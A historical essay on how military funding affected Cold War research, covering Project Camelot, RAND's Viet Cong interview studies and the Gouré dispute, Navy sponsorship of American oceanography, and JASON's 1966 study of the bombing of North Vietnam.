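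SORO's documents largely support the charge. Camelot's full title referred to "predicting and influencing" social change and the potential for internal war. In its task statement, the Army said the project would help it plan "advisory and assistance operations" in developing countries. Researchers who took the side of landless peasants might have asked which revolutions improved people's lives, or when a government had lost any claim to obedience. Camelot's planners intended to study what made conflicts worse, including military action. The project could therefore have produced findings critical of armies, but it would still have been advising governments on how to avoid being overthrown.

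The participants replied that they hoped to change the Army's mind. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist on the project, said its driving conviction was that non-violent means could achieve the goals people sought by violence. Her colleague Robert Boguslaw called Camelot an attempt to find "nonmilitary and nonviolent solutions". Horowitz reported that many of the researchers thought they could educate the Army and felt freer under military sponsorship than at a university. They seem to have been sincere, and their hope was not absurd, because if soldiers are going to intervene in other countries anyway, it may be better that they understand why people there are angry.

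But an adviser can be free to choose methods and still have no say over what the work is for. The plan gave the researchers no way to stop the Army from using a predictive model to help a repressive ally. Camelot is good evidence that the Army's involvement affected which questions were studied, but the project never reached any conclusions, so we can't tell whether the Army would have rewarded or punished particular ones.

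### Tighter control after the cancellation

The day after McNamara cancelled Camelot, the Army gave SORO a new task with a more explicit title, "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency". The staff were to break the old project into small studies and describe each by its own limited objective. The Army told them that Camelot's overall objectives were still a valid military requirement. It also advised them to avoid catchy project names and jargon, and to describe their work to outsiders in terms that universities and foreign governments would accept. This was a discouraging result for any researchers who had hoped to educate the Army, though they had had little time to try.

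In August President Lyndon Johnson told the State Department to set up a review of government-sponsored research abroad. The resulting Foreign Affairs Research Council examined projects that involved foreign travel, contact with foreign nationals or other sensitive activities, and exempted grants to universities. It considered the risk of diplomatic embarrassment but not scientific merit. In its first two years it refused only six of the 284 studies it reviewed, though in its first year it imposed extra conditions on 40 percent of projects. These conditions typically required a higher level of classification or closer coordination with American officials abroad.

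The Pentagon also classified more of the work. An August 1965 directive required secrecy for documents that implied American involvement in another country's internal conflicts. Researchers could disclose small studies, but not how those studies fitted into the larger purpose. SORO's staff needed the Army's approval to discuss their programme in public or contact foreign scientists. One subcontractor said he had worked without restrictions until the scandal. Several senior researchers left, and SORO changed its name in 1966.

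Before the scandal, Camelot was quite open by the standards of military research. The Army determined its purpose, academics designed it, and outsiders had the documents they needed to criticise it. Galtung could expose it because SORO had sent him the papers. The Pentagon concluded that openness was a risk, and later projects made less material available to critics. Nutini's lie also harmed people with no connection to the Army. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Year After Camelot* reports that the head of the University of Chile's journalism school had to cancel an opinion survey because the public would not cooperate.

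Historians disagree about how the affair affected American social science. Mark Solovey, in *Project Camelot and the 1960s Epistemological Revolution* (2001), argued that it led scholars to doubt whether social science could be objective or separate from politics. Rohde finds little such doubt in the first year or two. No American professional association condemned Camelot, and when someone at a joint scholarly meeting in December 1965 raised the ethics of military sponsorship, the panel "demolished" him, according to SORO's newsletter. Many academics were angrier about the State Department's review, which they considered censorship, than about the Army's money. Rohde's evidence for the immediate reaction is strong, but Solovey's argument could still hold for the later 1960s, when she too sees the gap between academic and military-funded researchers widening.

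### RAND's interviews of 1964

Camelot's critics objected to an assumption in its design, while RAND's interview project produced findings that could be disputed. The fullest account of the project is Mai Elliott's *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), a history that RAND commissioned and published. Elliott had been one of the project's Vietnamese interviewers, and she spoke to many former colleagues. But she had no security clearance, and RAND had destroyed much of its internal correspondence from the period, so her account relies heavily on participants' recollections, some of them four decades old. Martini, Brigham and colleagues (2010) examine her evidence in detail in *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*.

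An official on the State Department's planning staff proposed a study of why people joined the Viet Cong. Henry Rowen, who had co-written RAND's bomber basing study and was now working at the Pentagon, found the money there. McNamara wanted to know who the Viet Cong were and "what makes them tick". Nobody had studied this systematically because President Ngo Dinh Diem's government had refused American researchers access to prisoners and defectors until late 1963.

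*Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) describes how RAND conducted the interviews. Joseph Zasloff, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, began interviewing in Saigon in July 1964 with a team of Vietnamese scholars, and John Donnell of Temple University joined him in September. By 18 December they had completed 172 interviews, some lasting up to 25 hours. The report drew on a sample of 145 people held in prisons, camps and interrogation centres across South Vietnam. Of these, 65 percent were southern prisoners, including those who had spent years in North Vietnam before returning to fight, 21 percent were defectors, 11 percent were people the government had imprisoned as suspects, and 3 percent were northern prisoners.

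The team first used fixed questionnaires and tried to analyse the answers statistically. In November they decided the data would not support this and changed to longer, open conversations. They acknowledged that captivity could affect what people said, but thought the committed core of the movement held much the same views as the prisoners.

They found an organised and resilient enemy. The movement's core was men over 30 who had fought the French and saw the new war as a continuation of the old one. Younger recruits had mixed motives, including anger at injustice in their villages, poor prospects, dislike of the government's draft, and a taste for adventure. Soldiers belonged to three-man cells and attended regular sessions of criticism and self-criticism, which bound the units together and relieved tension. Morale generally seemed to be rising. Defectors mostly left because they missed their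 families or could not stand the hardship, and many were embarrassed about it.

Zasloff and Donnell also told officials that bombing and shelling were turning peasants towards the Viet Cong, which they said had become an alternative government in much of the countryside. According to Martini and colleagues, senior staff at American headquarters in Saigon could not believe that peasants were angry at people offering them roads and electricity. The young liaison officer thought his superiors would have stopped the study if they had known what it might find.

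In Washington the two men briefed John McNaughton, the assistant defence secretary whose office had sponsored the work. Rowen remembered telling McNaughton afterwards that they had signed up with the side that was going to lose, and McNaughton agreed. But McNaughton had already decided that the United States must be willing to "get bloodied" to show its allies that it kept its promises, and a report on the Viet Cong's motives could not rebut that argument. The final text circulated inside the government in March 1965, the month American ground troops landed at Da Nang.

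George Ball, the under-secretary of state and the best-known opponent of escalation inside the administration, did use the RAND study. His memorandum, in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, cites it as evidence that the Viet Cong were "deeply committed" and calls South Vietnam "a lost cause". Officials who opposed escalation could use the report to support their case, but it didn't change the outcome.

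### Gouré and air power

By late December 1964 RAND had begun a second phase, this time studying how particular weapons and tactics affected Viet Cong morale. Donnell and colleagues explained that this was important to learn "from an operational point of view." Guy Pauker, the third author of the 1964 report, had been looking for something officials could act on, and he wanted to know what the Viet Cong feared. As far as Elliott's account shows, nobody at the Pentagon ordered RAND to drop the earlier question. Pauker and others at RAND had seen that the answer was of little use to officials about to expand the war.

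Leon Gouré, who took over the project, was a specialist on the Soviet Union whose reports on Soviet civil defence had pleased the Air Force. After a short visit to Vietnam in the autumn of 1964 and a quick look through the interviews, he concluded that the Viet Cong feared air power most. *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities* (Goure and Thomson, 1965) was the first in his series of reports on the effects of military pressure and how psychological warfare might exploit them.

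Gouré claimed that bombing was weakening the Viet Cong without driving villagers to join them. He said he had found no one who joined directly because American or South Vietnamese fire had hurt civilians. He believed villagers blamed the Viet Cong for attracting the bombs. He also counted refugees as a gain, since people who fled to government areas no longer fed or supplied the insurgents.

Officials rewarded this version, and RAND's research budget for Vietnam rose from $100,000 to $1 million. Martini and colleagues report that much of the new money came from the Air Force. Gouré regularly briefed McNamara, as well as Congress and the press, and Walt Rostow used his work in optimistic speeches for President Johnson. But a *Los Angeles Times* reporter asked Gouré why the Viet Cong kept growing if the bombing was so effective, and even General William Westmoreland, the American commander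 in Vietnam, thought Gouré was a little too optimistic.

### Kellen's reading and RAND's response

Other RAND researchers who had conducted or read the interviews complained that Gouré was misreading them. RAND kept him in charge and brought in Konrad Kellen to review the evidence. Kellen had served in US Army intelligence in the Second World War and then worked for Radio Free Europe. He told Elliott, in an interview that Gladwell later broadcast in *Saigon, 1965*, that he had quickly come to think Gouré was "extremely partisan" in favour of South Vietnam.

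Kellen found the movement cohesive, as Zasloff and Donnell had. Malcolm Gladwell retells one of Kellen's examples in a BBC essay, *Could One Man Have Shortened the Vietnam War?* (2013). An interviewer asked a Viet Cong officer whether his side could win, and he said no. Later in the interview, the officer said that the Americans could not win either. Kellen thought the two answers together showed someone who would fight on without expecting victory, and would therefore be very hard to defeat. The first answer alone suggests a demoralised man.

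In September 1966 Kellen wrote to Gouré asking whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong after being bombed, and whether tactical considerations should be the only test for killing people. RAND then sent a manager, Gus Shubert, to inspect the Saigon office. Shubert found the staff demoralised and judged Gouré's methods shabby and his conclusions unreliable. He wanted to control Gouré's briefings of senior officials, and decades later he was still angry that he had failed. RAND withdrew Gouré from Vietnam in April 1967, about two years after he began promoting his conclusions. Gouré later returned for another project and was much less optimistic.

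RAND's internal criticism worked in that colleagues spotted the problem and managers eventually acted on it. But the managers were slow, and private doubts did not stop Gouré from briefing the people who ran the war. The managers had an obvious reason to hesitate, because Gouré was bringing in most of the money.

### Did the sponsor change the findings?

In this dispute, analysts at one institute reached opposite conclusions from the same collection of interviews. Research of this kind usually lacks such a comparison, though this one is less clean than it first appears.

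Zasloff and Donnell finished interviewing in December 1964, before the sustained American bombing of 1965, while Gouré's main reports covered 1965 and early 1966. Morale could really have fallen in between. Kellen's work overlapped in time with Gouré's, but he also used later interviews. By January 1967 the file held more than 1,000 interviews and 35,000 pages (Denton, 1967, *Two Analytical Aids for Use with the Rand Interviews*), so two honest readers could have spent their time on very different parts of it.

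The mix of people matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of prisoners and 80 percent of defectors describe low morale. In a sample with 21 percent defectors, as in 1964, the overall figure is

0.79 × 20% + 0.21 × 80% ≈ 33%.

If defectors make up half the sample, it rises to 50 percent, although nobody's morale has changed.

The analysts were also partly answering different questions. A soldier can be terrified of aircraft and still be determined to fight, so Gouré's claim about fear was compatible with the 1964 report. They clearly disagreed about whether bombing helped the Viet Cong to recruit, and Gouré's evidence on this was weak. The 1964 interviews showed that young recruits usually had several motives, so someone looking for people who joined directly because of a bomb would find few, even if bombing had helped persuade many others. The interviewees had also been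 captured by the South Vietnamese government or had defected to it, which gave them a reason to blame the Viet Cong. Their testimony therefore deserved more weight when they defended the Viet Cong than when they criticised it.

Gouré probably misread the evidence. Colleagues who knew the interviews said so at the time, and Shubert reached the same view on the spot. Government intelligence reports and a bombing study by JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, also contradicted him on air power. The Viet Cong's part in the Tet offensive of early 1968, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, was hard to reconcile with collapsing morale.

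It is much less certain that the Air Force's money caused the misreading. Gouré had formed his main conclusion by the autumn of 1964, before the budget grew. Kellen, Zasloff and Donnell worked for the same institute and the same Pentagon sponsors but came to the opposite view, so dependence on the Pentagon was not enough to determine a finding. The money seems to have worked mainly by selection. RAND researchers held several opinions, and Gouré, whose opinion suited the Air Force, got the larger budget, the project's leadership and regular briefings with McNamara.

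### Release and dissent

RAND did not punish its researchers for the unwelcome report. Zasloff continued to write for the project, and *User's Guide to the Rand Interviews in Vietnam* (Davison, 1972) lists several later studies under his name. Gerald Hickey, a RAND anthropologist whose 1962 criticism of a programme for resettling villagers had offended powerful people at the Pentagon, stayed on the payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher.

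The Pentagon did not release the 1964 findings until March 1971, six years after officials had received the report. In April 1970 Stephen Hosmer of RAND completed a confidential study predicting that the communists would kill very large numbers of people if they won. Colleagues criticised its reasoning, but the prediction helped President Nixon's case against a quick withdrawal. The Pentagon declassified the study within about a month and gave it to the press. The earlier study may have contained more wartime information that needed protecting, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. RAND's managers could also delay work. According to Martini and colleagues, David Mozingo wrote a paper in 1966 that anticipated a major offensive by Hanoi. He said that RAND had "reviewed [it] to death" and then released it after Tet to show that it had known all along.

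Outside researchers could not properly check the dispute until the 1970s, when the interviews became available. By 1975 RAND was acknowledging in its reissued reports that its Vietnam researchers had disagreed on substance. Historians have since used the interviews extensively, but in 1965 and 1966, when resolving the dispute could have affected the bombing, only people inside the government and its contractors could compare Gouré's claims with the transcripts.

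In October 1969 six RAND researchers wrote to newspapers calling for the United States to leave Vietnam within a year. One of them recalled that RAND had until then tolerated dissent as long as it stayed private. Many colleagues were furious and said an institute owed the government the same discretion a lawyer owes a client. Some complained that the letter had put the Air Force's funding at risk. Four researchers published a reply opposing withdrawal. The historian Edwin Moise notes that the six had done considerably more work on Vietnam than the four.

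## Navy funding and American oceanography

RAND's Vietnam researchers disagreed about what their interviews meant. American oceanographers had few such disputes with the US Navy, their main funder after 1945, because the Navy usually had no preferred answer. It wanted accurate facts about the sea, since a submarine can hit a ridge missing from its chart. Historians instead debate which questions oceanographers neglected because of Navy funding and who could see the data. The main study is Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021), which follows three laboratories: the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, and the Lamont Geological Observatory at Columbia University.

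### The scale and terms of the support

Before the Second World War, no American made a living by studying the ocean beyond coastal waters. Scripps had 11 scientists, and Woods Hole was mainly a summer laboratory. War work changed both institutions. Goodman (1966), in *The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution*, puts the Woods Hole staff at about 60 in the summer of 1940, 340 in 1945 and 550 in 1966. In 1946 the Woods Hole director, Columbus Iselin, warned that the institution could not hope to work offshore without government subsidy. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), founded that year, gave Woods Hole a contract to study circulation, temperature and salinity in the western North Atlantic, and in 1954 provided a new laboratory building.

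*The Scripps Institution of Oceanography* (Sargent, 1965) reports that ONR became the largest single source of funds at Scripps, where the payroll exceeded 800 by 1965. It also lists the State of California, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Atomic Energy Commission as funders. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of Oreskes's book in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore overstates ONR's role when it calls the agency the sole patron of American oceanography for several decades. Sargent was ONR's own liaison officer at Scripps and had no obvious reason to play down its role.

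Scientists mostly proposed their own projects. Briscoe, a former ONR manager who wrote a hostile review of Oreskes's book, says the office looked for the best researchers and let them do what they wanted. He worked at Woods Hole in the early 1970s and recalls finding a document in which ONR had invented a "military relevance" for his group's research so that it could pay for work the scientists had already chosen.

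Oreskes doubts that the money came without conditions. The law required ONR to serve the Navy's mission, and other Navy bureaus with more practical needs also paid for ocean research. Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish choosing a field from choosing a project. Briscoe himself says that the Navy limited itself to broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. A good scientist could be very free within those areas, but someone who wanted to study squid had a harder time.

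### Deep-ocean circulation

Sonar detects submarines by sound, and changes in water temperature bend the sound's path. The Navy therefore became interested in the thermocline, the layer between warm surface water and cold deep water where temperature drops quickly. In 1937, scientists on Woods Hole's ship *Atlantis* worked with a naval vessel off Cuba to find out how the daily warming of the sea affected sound.

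The thermocline was also a scientific puzzle. Heat mixes downwards from the surface, so the warm layer ought to thicken over time. If it doesn't, cold water must be rising from below, and that water must have sunk somewhere else. Henry Stommel of Woods Hole and the physicist Arnold Arons developed a model in which density differences and the Earth's rotation together drive deep-ocean currents. Until then oceanographers had disagreed about whether such currents existed and what could drive them.

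Many senior scientists cite the Stommel-Arons model as pure research that the Navy happened to fund. Oreskes thinks the Navy contributed more than money. In a review of her book *Science on a Mission*, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge quote her argument that the Navy's practical problems made researchers look closely at a feature of the sea that almost all their colleagues had overlooked. Her argument depends on a plausible guess about what Stommel would otherwise have noticed. If she is right, the Navy's interests led to a better question without making the answer less reliable. Stommel and Arons published the model openly, so any oceanographer could test it.

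Wave research developed similarly. Scripps took it up because the Navy needed to predict surf for landings. By 1965 Walter Munk and his colleagues there were using swell that reached California to date and locate storms in the Antarctic and Indian Oceans. Longer swell travels faster, so they could work out from the change in wavelength as the swell arrived how long ago it had set out, and therefore how far it had come.

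### Sea-floor maps and continental drift

The Navy needed to know where underwater ridges and cliffs were, but had little interest in why they were there. Geologists wanted to know why, because the shape of the sea floor could help settle whether the continents had moved. With Navy ships and money, oceanographers mapped ridges and trenches in unprecedented detail during the 1950s and 1960s. But the Navy classified the detailed depth data, so the oceanographers could not share it with colleagues who lacked security clearance. Many of those colleagues were geologists, who were better placed to interpret the data, according to *L'océan sous surveillance* (Jouvenet, 2022).

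Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist, developed the idea of sea-floor spreading, in which new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outwards. He thought secrecy was holding his science back, and he tried through his Navy contacts to get important data declassified, but failed. Other researchers partly got round the rules by "degrading" their data, publishing coarse maps that showed the general shape of the sea floor without revealing the detailed measurements. Outsiders had no means of checking these maps.

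Clearance rules also determined who could take part. Foreign scientists were ineligible, and suspicion could exclude people already in the United States. Harald Sverdrup, the Norwegian director of Scripps, had welcomed Navy money against the wishes of some of his faculty. During the war, those faculty members accused him of being a Nazi, and the authorities denied him clearance. The denial made it doubtful that he could direct a laboratory whose post-war work would be partly secret, and he left the country and oceanography.

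Oreskes concludes that secrecy delayed plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of moving plates. As evidence, she cites a 1966 complaint by the president of the American Geophysical Union that earth scientists read too much into limited data. Geophysicists had by then collected more data than ever before, but even the president, who worked closely with the Air Force, seems not to have known how much there was.

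The length of the delay is far less certain. According to publicity reproduced by Milsom, Oreskes argued in a 2025 lecture that the main pieces of plate tectonics were already in place in the 1930s. But most American geologists had rejected continental drift in the 1920s, when the Navy had no such data to hide, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. The Navy also paid for much of the research that eventually persuaded them, including work on magnetic stripes in the sea floor. Plate tectonics would probably have come sooner if the Navy had funded the same surveys and released the results, but it might have come even later without the Navy. Oreskes acknowledges that nobody can prove an advance would have happened under other conditions.

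Briscoe accepts that classifying sea-floor data inhibited research, but he objects that Oreskes does not clearly separate the harm done by secrecy from the harm done by a sponsor directing the work. His objection is reasonable, because a civilian agency that classified its maps would have caused the same harm, and the Navy could have released its maps without changing how it chose projects.

### *Alvin*

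*Alvin* is a small submersible that Woods Hole operated with Navy money. Oreskes shows that the Navy paid for it because it wanted to salvage objects from deep water and develop a long-range system for detecting Soviet submarines. Few scientists at Woods Hole could think of much use for it while it was being planned, although popular histories often suggest that scientists wanted it to look for hydrothermal vents, where hot water rises through the sea floor and supports animals that do not depend on sunlight. Scientists diving in *Alvin* found vents near the Galápagos Islands in 1977.

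For its first three years *Alvin* worked mainly for the Navy. In 1966 it helped search for a hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the Mediterranean after two American military aircraft collided. The bomb lay about 870 metres down, and the recovery took 80 days. When other agencies began to share the costs, scientists got more time in the vessel. In the 1970s a French-American expedition took it to the mid-ocean ridge west of the Azores. Researchers had expected a quiet sea floor, but they saw debris from eruptions and landslides.

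The best-known project the Navy refused was the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich's 1965 proposal to use *Alvin* to search for giant squid. Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid in 2004, as Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* recounts. Briscoe replies that every funder has to refuse some proposals, so this refusal proves nothing about the field as a whole. One refusal is weak evidence, but Oreskes's more general finding, which Jouvenet quotes, is harder to dismiss. She found that the Navy dropped projects that no longer seemed useful to it, even when scientists insisted on their intellectual value.

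Oreskes also claims that later accounts "expunged" *Alvin*'s military years. Scientists used to joke about painting their projects blue, meaning they presented pure research as useful to the Navy. She thinks they more often painted them white, presenting military work as pure research. Briscoe's simpler explanation is that some of the articles Oreskes cites were about the vessel's scientific dives and didn't need to list the others. The reviewer for *Issues in Science and Technology*, who liked the book, also thought "expunged" might be too strong.

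### The revolt at Woods Hole

Scientists worried about Navy influence before the Navy provided much money. In the late 1930s, a group of conservative faculty at Scripps opposed Navy funding because they expected government control to follow. A similar fear led to an open revolt at Woods Hole in the early 1960s.

The revolt was against Paul Fye, a chemist who had worked on underwater explosives for the Navy during the war. According to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, its trustees made him director in 1958 partly because he understood Navy and other government funding. A group of researchers, with Stommel among its leaders, came to believe that Fye was too responsive to the Navy and not interested enough in basic science, even though Stommel's own model owed much to a Navy problem. The group argued that scientists who looked only at assigned problems would miss unexpected discoveries,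 and that the institution should study the ocean's biology and chemistry as well as its physics.

Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Palace Revolution, 1961-1962*, a guide to the surviving papers, dates the formal complaints to 19 December 1961. The executive committee declared its support for Fye the same day, having accepted a policy he had presented a week earlier. Oreskes writes that the rebels asked the trustees to seek Fye's resignation and that the institution drove them out. Fye stayed until 1977.

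Briscoe says that there were very few dissenters, and that the military never told their leaders, Stommel and Bill von Arx, what to do. That may well be true, but their complaint was about the direction of the whole laboratory. Their small number also proves little, since Stommel was among the leading theorists in the field. Those who lost out had more reason to leave, so the people who remained would have included more who were content with the arrangement.

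Fye himself had admitted part of the problem in a 1959 letter to the NSF. He called ONR's support generous and, for physical oceanography, unrestrictive, but said there was too little of it to give the laboratory real freedom. Its research programmes therefore relied, he wrote, on links with military projects, which had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself". Briscoe points out that Fye had a reason to say this, because he was asking the NSF for money. Even so, Fye's account fits the rebels' complaint quite well, although he did not side with them.

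### Marine life and climate

Oreskes argues that the Navy's priorities produced ignorance as well as knowledge. Oceanographers came to see the sea as a medium through which sound and submarines travel, and paid much less attention to the life in it. For example, when sonar operators kept hearing a noise like static during the war, Martin Johnson of Scripps traced it to snapping shrimp, whose habitats and active hours could be predicted around the world. Such work was useful to the Navy, which had little reason to study how its own noise affected animals.

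This gap became important in the 1990s, when oceanographers proposed using sound to measure the warming of the sea. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so a pulse that takes about 55 minutes to travel 5,000 kilometres arrives roughly a tenth of a second sooner if the water along its path warms by a hundredth of a degree. The oceanographers had not properly considered whether the pulses might disturb whales and other animals. They were dismissive when marine biologists and members of the public objected, and a California court later ruled against them. Decades of Navy work had left them with few ties to marine biologists and little experience of dealing with the public.

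This can happen without anyone falsifying a measurement. The oceanographers could be right about temperature, currents and sound while knowing very little about how sound affects whales. Briscoe searched the book for a result that Navy money had corrupted and could not find one. This counts strongly against the claim that military money made the findings unreliable, but it does not address the charge that important subjects went unstudied.

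The neglect was only partial, and the Navy was not its only cause. Marine biology was one of the three divisions at Scripps in 1965, and Woods Hole had a biology department. The National Academies' *50 Years of Ocean Discovery* (2000) describes how the NSF's biologists declined in the late 1950s to help plan a large new ship for Woods Hole, because they thought biologists needed their own facilities. The Navy eventually paid for some of the missing research. Briscoe says that while at ONR he funded, but did not direct, several National Research Council studies of underwater sound and marine mammals.

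Oreskes also believes that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s through the 1970s if military priorities had not prevailed. Because the ocean is so important to the climate, this may be the most serious gap in their research. However, her claim is about what the whole field might have done, and a different funder might not have thought the subject urgent in 1955 either.

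### Forman, Kevles and the missing comparison

Historians of physics had already debated how military funding affected research. Paul Forman claimed in 1987 that it had turned American physicists away from understanding nature and towards technical feats and gadgets. By his figures, reproduced in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military provided 96 percent of funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

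Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), agreed that defence agencies had been the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but held that physicists had kept control of their intellectual agenda. He also rejected the concept of distortion itself, arguing that physics has no fixed essence and is whatever physicists do. On this view, a historian can describe the physics that happened but has no undistorted version to compare it with.

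Kevles is right that nobody can observe the physics of a world without the Cold War. But he objects mostly to the word "distortion", and historians can still ask the narrower question of whether the same scientists would have studied different things with a different funder. The most direct evidence would be a full set of proposals, accepted and refused, with judgments of their quality from the time. If the Navy regularly turned down good biology and accepted mediocre acoustics, its preferences were shaping the field. Historians could also look at what scientists said they wanted to study, what they did when their funder changed, and the same science in countries with different funders.

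Oreskes's strongest evidence is about what scientists wanted. The revolt and Hess's attempts to release data show that some objected at the time, which is better evidence than a historian's later view of what they ought to have studied. She also gives plenty of evidence on changes of patron, including the new uses of *Alvin*. Her evidence on proposals is thinner because she describes particular refusals without showing how often the Navy refused each kind of work. She says little about other countries. Jouvenet found the archival detail convincing, but was slightly puzzled that such broad conclusions rested on so few institutions, all of them American.

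She makes a good case that oceanographers did not fully control their agenda, but she can't measure how much they lost. She thinks Forman and Kevles were each right in what they asserted and wrong in what they denied. Prescod-Weinstein (2022), in *Even underwater, money talks*, points out that strong personalities also affected when military money led to results, which further complicates the book's evidence.

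Scientists' own accounts don't settle how Navy funding affected their research. When ONR commissioned interviews for an anniversary in 2000, most of the researchers praised it for supporting basic science, but ONR had chosen people it had funded. Watkins and Ohnesorge argue that a dominant funder can change how scientists describe their own motives, through shared beliefs or self-deception. That is a reason to prefer letters written at the time to later interviews. Briscoe replies that people also tailor letters to their readers, and he recommends Gary Weir's *An Ocean in Common* (2001), which draws on both interviews and archives.

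*Issues in Science and Technology* wanted more of the Navy's perspective. Oreskes explains in a note that studying it in any detail would have required a security clearance, which would have allowed the military to review and censor her book.

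## JASON: academic scientists advising the Pentagon

JASON is a group of academic scientists who began advising the Pentagon in 1960. Its members keep their university posts and give the government part of each summer, so they can offend a sponsor without risking their careers. The Navy's oceanographers, by contrast, needed the Navy's ships, and many needed its money to stay employed. But JASON as a group still needs an agency to hold its main contract, and it nearly closed in 2002 and again in 2019 when the Pentagon withdrew.

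### How JASON works

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, about 20 physicists founded JASON to advise on nuclear matters. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists with top-secret clearances who meet for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten government agencies bring them questions. JASON takes only specific, answerable questions, replies with technical arguments and declines to advise on policy.

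JASON's managers choose new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. The Pentagon picks the members of its other science boards, often from the defence industry. Because JASON selects its own members, a sponsor can't fill it with friends, though a group that picks its own successors may also preserve its blind spots. Few members can have joined for the money, since JASON paid $850 a day in 2004 and they could have earned about ten times that from industry.

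A managing contractor handles JASON's contracts and logistics. This was the Institute for Defense Analyses during the Vietnam War and the non-profit MITRE Corporation in 2019. Agencies propose the subjects, but JASON negotiates the questions and can turn work down. By 2011 it had studied whether Navy sonar was causing whales to beach themselves, a subject the Navy's oceanographers had long neglected.

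Officials told Finkbeiner that they went to JASON when they suspected their own advisers of being too polite about a failing technology. For example, the Pentagon cancelled an electric gun for the Army on JASON's advice because the gun could not be made small enough to fit on a tank. The same officials said they asked JASON only when they really wanted the answer. JASON's blunt findings therefore went to sponsors who were at least prepared to hear them, and we can learn little from those findings about the questions that other officials avoided asking.

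Half to three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011, and JASON did not formally track what happened to them. Unclassified studies may also stay private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* describes a JASON report that the government withheld when someone requested it under freedom-of-information law.

The main history of JASON is Finkbeiner's book *The Jasons* (2006), for which she interviewed 36 members, roughly half the total according to the Federation of American Scientists. The physicist Panofsky called it excellent in a review also titled *The Jasons* (2006). Farmelo, in *Fairweather fixers of US war machine*, thought it too journalistic to be a serious historical study, and wanted a historian to get closer to JASON's members and to the government. Members' recollections are the best evidence for much of what JASON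 did, but members have a reputation to defend.

### The 1966 study of the bombing

About a year into the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, four prominent scientists from Harvard and MIT offered to organise a summer study of technical aspects of the war. McNamara accepted in April 1966, and the Pentagon arranged the study through JASON. The participants in "the JASON study" were not all JASON members. The *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, gives a final total of 67 participants, including 20 staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses.

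The participants met in Wellesley, Massachusetts, on 13 June for ten days of briefings by officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. They then split into four groups to work on technical rather than political questions. In one report, finished at the end of August, they examined whether the bombing was reducing the North's ability to support the war in the South. They found that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support operations at their current level.

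The scientists argued that North Vietnam was a poor target because it was a farming country whose industry produced little of military value. The Soviet Union and China provided most of the essential supplies that its forces needed from outside, and the North passed them on. These supplies used only a small fraction of its transport network, and it had plenty of spare labour for repairs. Intelligence analysts put the damage from the bombing at about $86 million by mid-July 1966. In 1965 alone, the North's allies had given it an estimated $250 million to $400 million in aid, roughly three to five times as much.

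The report also covered the attacks on fuel storage, the newest part of the campaign, which began on 29 June. Within about a month, American aircraft had destroyed roughly 70 percent of the North's bulk storage capacity. But the trucks carrying supplies south through Laos used less than 5 percent of the North's petroleum, so the scientists doubted that fuel shortages would slow them.

The finding of no measurable effect did not prove that the bombing had no effect, because the flow of men and supplies was rising and nobody could observe how much faster it might have risen without the bombing. The scientists also found no firm basis for deciding whether *any* feasible level of military effort would achieve the stated objectives, a broader criticism that did not depend on this comparison. The bombing's supporters therefore could not justify more of it merely by showing that it had destroyed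 more targets.

The participants relied on the government's own intelligence, and outsiders could not check their work. By September, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had agreed that the attacks on fuel had failed, which gave the study some support from inside the government. JASON kept its access despite the unwelcome result of 1966, and produced a second, harsher study in 1967. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) quotes the second study's finding that the flow of men and supplies had greatly increased since the bombing began.

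McNamara heard the first study's conclusions on 30 August and flew to Massachusetts a week later to discuss them further. The Pentagon Papers say the reports had "a powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on him. In October, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* proposed holding the bombing steady and building a barrier against infiltration for about $1 billion. In January 1967 he told two Senate committees that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow to the South.

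The study did not stop the bombing, which continued until 1968. McNamara was already losing faith in the bombing, so the scientists may have given him arguments more than they changed his mind. They were well placed to do so because they had helped build American weapons and had no public association with academic critics of the war. They also offered him an alternative, which RAND's discouraging interview report of 1965 had not given officials.

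### The sensor barrier

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested the alternative, a barrier, to the Pentagon in January 1966 as a way to stop the bombing. The American commander in the Pacific objected that it would need seven or eight divisions and might take up to four years. On 26 April McNamara asked for the summer study to examine a "fence" across the infiltration trails. The sponsor had therefore influenced the recommendation as well as the subject, although the scientists changed the design considerably.

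The scientists proposed a barrier supported mostly from the air. Aircraft would scatter small mines over an area of about 100 by 5 kilometres, and acoustic sensors would detect the explosions when people walked through it. Other sensors, about a mile apart along the roads, would listen for trucks. Patrol aircraft would monitor the signals day and night and direct strike aircraft to drop cluster bombs. The scientists estimated that the system would use 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month, and cost about $800 million a year.

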